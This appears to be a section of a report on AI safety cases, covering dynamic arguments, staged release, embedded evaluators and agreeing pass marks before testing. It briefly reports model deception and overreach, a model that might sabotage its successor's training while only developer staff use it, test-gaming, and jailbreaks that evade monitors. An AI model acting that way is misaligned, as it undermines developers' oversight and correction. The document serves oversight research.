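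The guidelines address flaws that begin in training, such as the deception and overreach that kept GPT-6.1 Astra from launching. They are less relevant to misuse. For example, SecureBio found GPT-6.2 Astra's weak refusals about DNA screening only 18 days before release, and a safety case about containment and monitoring might not have revealed them sooner. The guidelines are also too new to have much of a track record.

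They may not lead to earlier releases, either. Bu expected them to lengthen training and raise costs. If senior leaders take ten days to approve a training run and this saves ten days of repairs before launch, customers get the model on the same date. The gap between finished safety work and release looks shorter only because the delay has moved to a stage that outsiders can't see.

### Updating the argument after release

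A safety case can also go out of date once people start using the model. Haddon-Cave complained that safety cases "languish on shelves". *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Cârlan and colleagues, 2024) proposes a remedy for AI, borrowed from self-driving cars. The developer ties each claim in the safety case to a measurement and sets a limit for it. When the measurement passes the limit, software flags the claim and everything that depends on it, and staff revise the argument.

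For example, a developer might claim that its filter misses at most one dangerous request in 1,000, and check a sample of requests every week. If the sample suggests a rate of three in 1,000, the software flags the claim about the filter and the overall claim that the model is safe to sell. Staff can then see which parts of the argument need attention without rereading all of it.

This should make later sign-offs quicker because the developer starts from a current argument, but it does little to speed up the first one. Cârlan and colleagues wrote that the initial argument remains paramount, especially for the most severe risks. They demonstrated the method on a template about cyberattacks, not on a product in use.

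The main danger is that a developer will sign with items open and promise to close them through monitoring. That is reasonable for a fault that causes small, visible harm, but not for one whose first sign would be a catastrophe. Measurements also include only what the monitors detect, so if attackers find a jailbreak that the monitors miss, the results will look no worse.

### Releasing in stages

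In a **staged release**, the developer gives the model to a few users first and adds more as the evidence improves, so it has less to prove at each step. Safety engineers normally do something similar. Haddon-Cave endorsed two York researchers' view that a safety case should argue that the risks are under control, since no system is absolutely safe and most go into service with limitations.

A developer can use the formula for failure-free tests to set the size of each stage. After *n* tests without a failure, it can be 90 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 2.3/*n*. If it will accept an average of one missed dangerous request a day, it can admit users who together send up to *n*/2.3 dangerous requests a day. It could therefore open a first stage with 100 such requests a day after 230 failure-free tests, and a second with 1,000 a day after 2,302.

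Of the remedies here, releasing a model to a small group first does the most to make the last evidence easier to gather. But the first users may not resemble the later ones. The 20 or so partners who previewed GPT-5.6 could show OpenAI whether its safeguards blocked too many ordinary requests. Trusted partners are unlikely to attack a model as criminals would, though, so a month without incidents among them is weak evidence of what will happen when the public has access.

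Staged release also depends on the company being able to stop the release. Buhl and colleagues treat both publishing a model's weights and offering access through a company's servers as deployment. A company can widen or withdraw access through its servers, but it can't recall weights that people have downloaded.

The first stage may be the riskiest for some dangers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a model could act against its developer while only the developer's staff are using it, often long before release. For example, it might try to corrupt its successor's training. Limiting the number of customers does not prevent this.

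### More evaluators, and evaluators inside the company

If developers really waited in a queue for one reviewer, a second reviewer would help enormously. In the earlier example, a reviewer who was busy 90 per cent of the time and took two weeks per review left developers waiting 18 weeks. With two reviewers sharing the same work, each is busy for a fraction *u* = 0.45 of the time, and the average wait is

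*W* = *S* × *u*²/(1 − *u*²) = 2 × 0.2025/0.7975 ≈ 0.5 weeks

Adding a second reviewer shortens the wait from 18 weeks to about three and a half days, though the review itself still takes two weeks, for a total of about 2.5 weeks. Clearer safety cases from developers could shorten the total slightly more. If they halved the length of a review, a single reviewer would be busy 45 per cent of the time, the same as each of the two reviewers. The wait would be about 0.8 weeks and the review would take one week, for a total of 1.8 weeks.

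Neither change would make a release earlier if the developer doesn't wait for reviews. But a larger staff could have done more in the three working days that the UK AI Security Institute had for Claude Opus 4.6.

Embedding evaluators inside a company is meant to solve a different problem. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a team from METR "employee-like access". Dmytro Syzov (2026) described the terms in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, an article on a Ukrainian news site. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories such as customer data and model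 architecture. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

An embedded evaluator can start before there is a final checkpoint and doesn't have to learn how the company works each time. Someone inside Google could have asked what "internal deployment" meant in Google DeepMind's safety case. Apollo Research argues that tests of the final checkpoint could not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

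OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that they were given less than the employee-level access Altman had promised in September. Apollo's team will spend four months examining four claims, including that training did not reward models for working against their developers. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can say if OpenAI declines to confirm something.

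Apollo's six people will put in up to 24 person-months, about six times the effort that reviewers put into Google DeepMind's safety case. An assessment on this scale is too slow to require of every model before launch. But it can make the later, shorter review of each model easier, because the evaluators will already know how OpenAI trains and monitors its models.

METR's two autumn reviews of Anthropic are some evidence that access changes what evaluators find, because the one with deeper access cast doubt on whether the models were still below an early warning threshold. The reviews covered different risks, though, so access may not explain all of the difference.

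Access alone is not enough, since QinetiQ could have read BAE Systems' reports and didn't. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that expertise and repeatable tests also matter. Embedded evaluators may also come to share the assumptions of the people they work beside. Amodei wants a law requiring embedded evaluators, but METR still can't stop a launch.

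### Agreeing the pass mark before the test

If the threshold is likely to be disputed, a developer can instead write down in advance what result would be good enough, as the nuclear utility did when it planned 5,000 simulated emergencies without a failure. The executives still have to argue about acceptable risk, but they do it months before launch, when no customers are waiting and nobody knows which answer would favour the company.

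Agreeing beforehand also prevents a statistical error. Suppose an unsafe model has a 5 per cent chance of passing each of ten independent tests by luck. If the developer chooses one test in advance, the model has a 5 per cent chance of getting through. If the developer runs all ten and then counts only the most favourable result, the chance rises to 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent.

Other industries have standards that help set the pass mark. Feakins and colleagues describe **safety integrity levels**, which use the assessed danger to determine how far a safeguard must reduce the risk. Carmakers use a version of this. AI companies have labels that look similar, such as "High" and "Critical", but they set them voluntarily, and the industry has no agreed requirements for them. Feakins and colleagues consider this one of the biggest obstacles to AI safety cases.

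British safety law has a more flexible standard, requiring risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable". Whoever is responsible for a system can stop reducing a risk when the expense and effort of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. If a catastrophe counted as infinitely bad, even a tiny chance of one would rule out every AI release, and this standard avoids that result. But two executives can read the same test results and disagree about what is grossly disproportionate, and more results may not resolve their disagreement.

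OpenAI has proposed that all leading developers be required to show that their safeguards work before building models beyond agreed limits. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the first check would test how well people can monitor a model. The proposal doesn't specify where the limits would be or how a developer would pass.

A pass mark can also be wrong. Developers may train a model to do well on the agreed test without making it safer, or the model may have a dangerous ability that nobody anticipated. Feakins and colleagues similarly object to turning safety cases into fixed rules, because the method is supposed to adapt to each system. A developer could allow for this by letting reviewers add requirements, but not remove any, after seeing the results.

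OpenAI might have saved time with GPT-6 Astra if it had already agreed on what safeguards a Critical model needed. Its staff could then have started work on them sooner, though they would still have had to build and test them.
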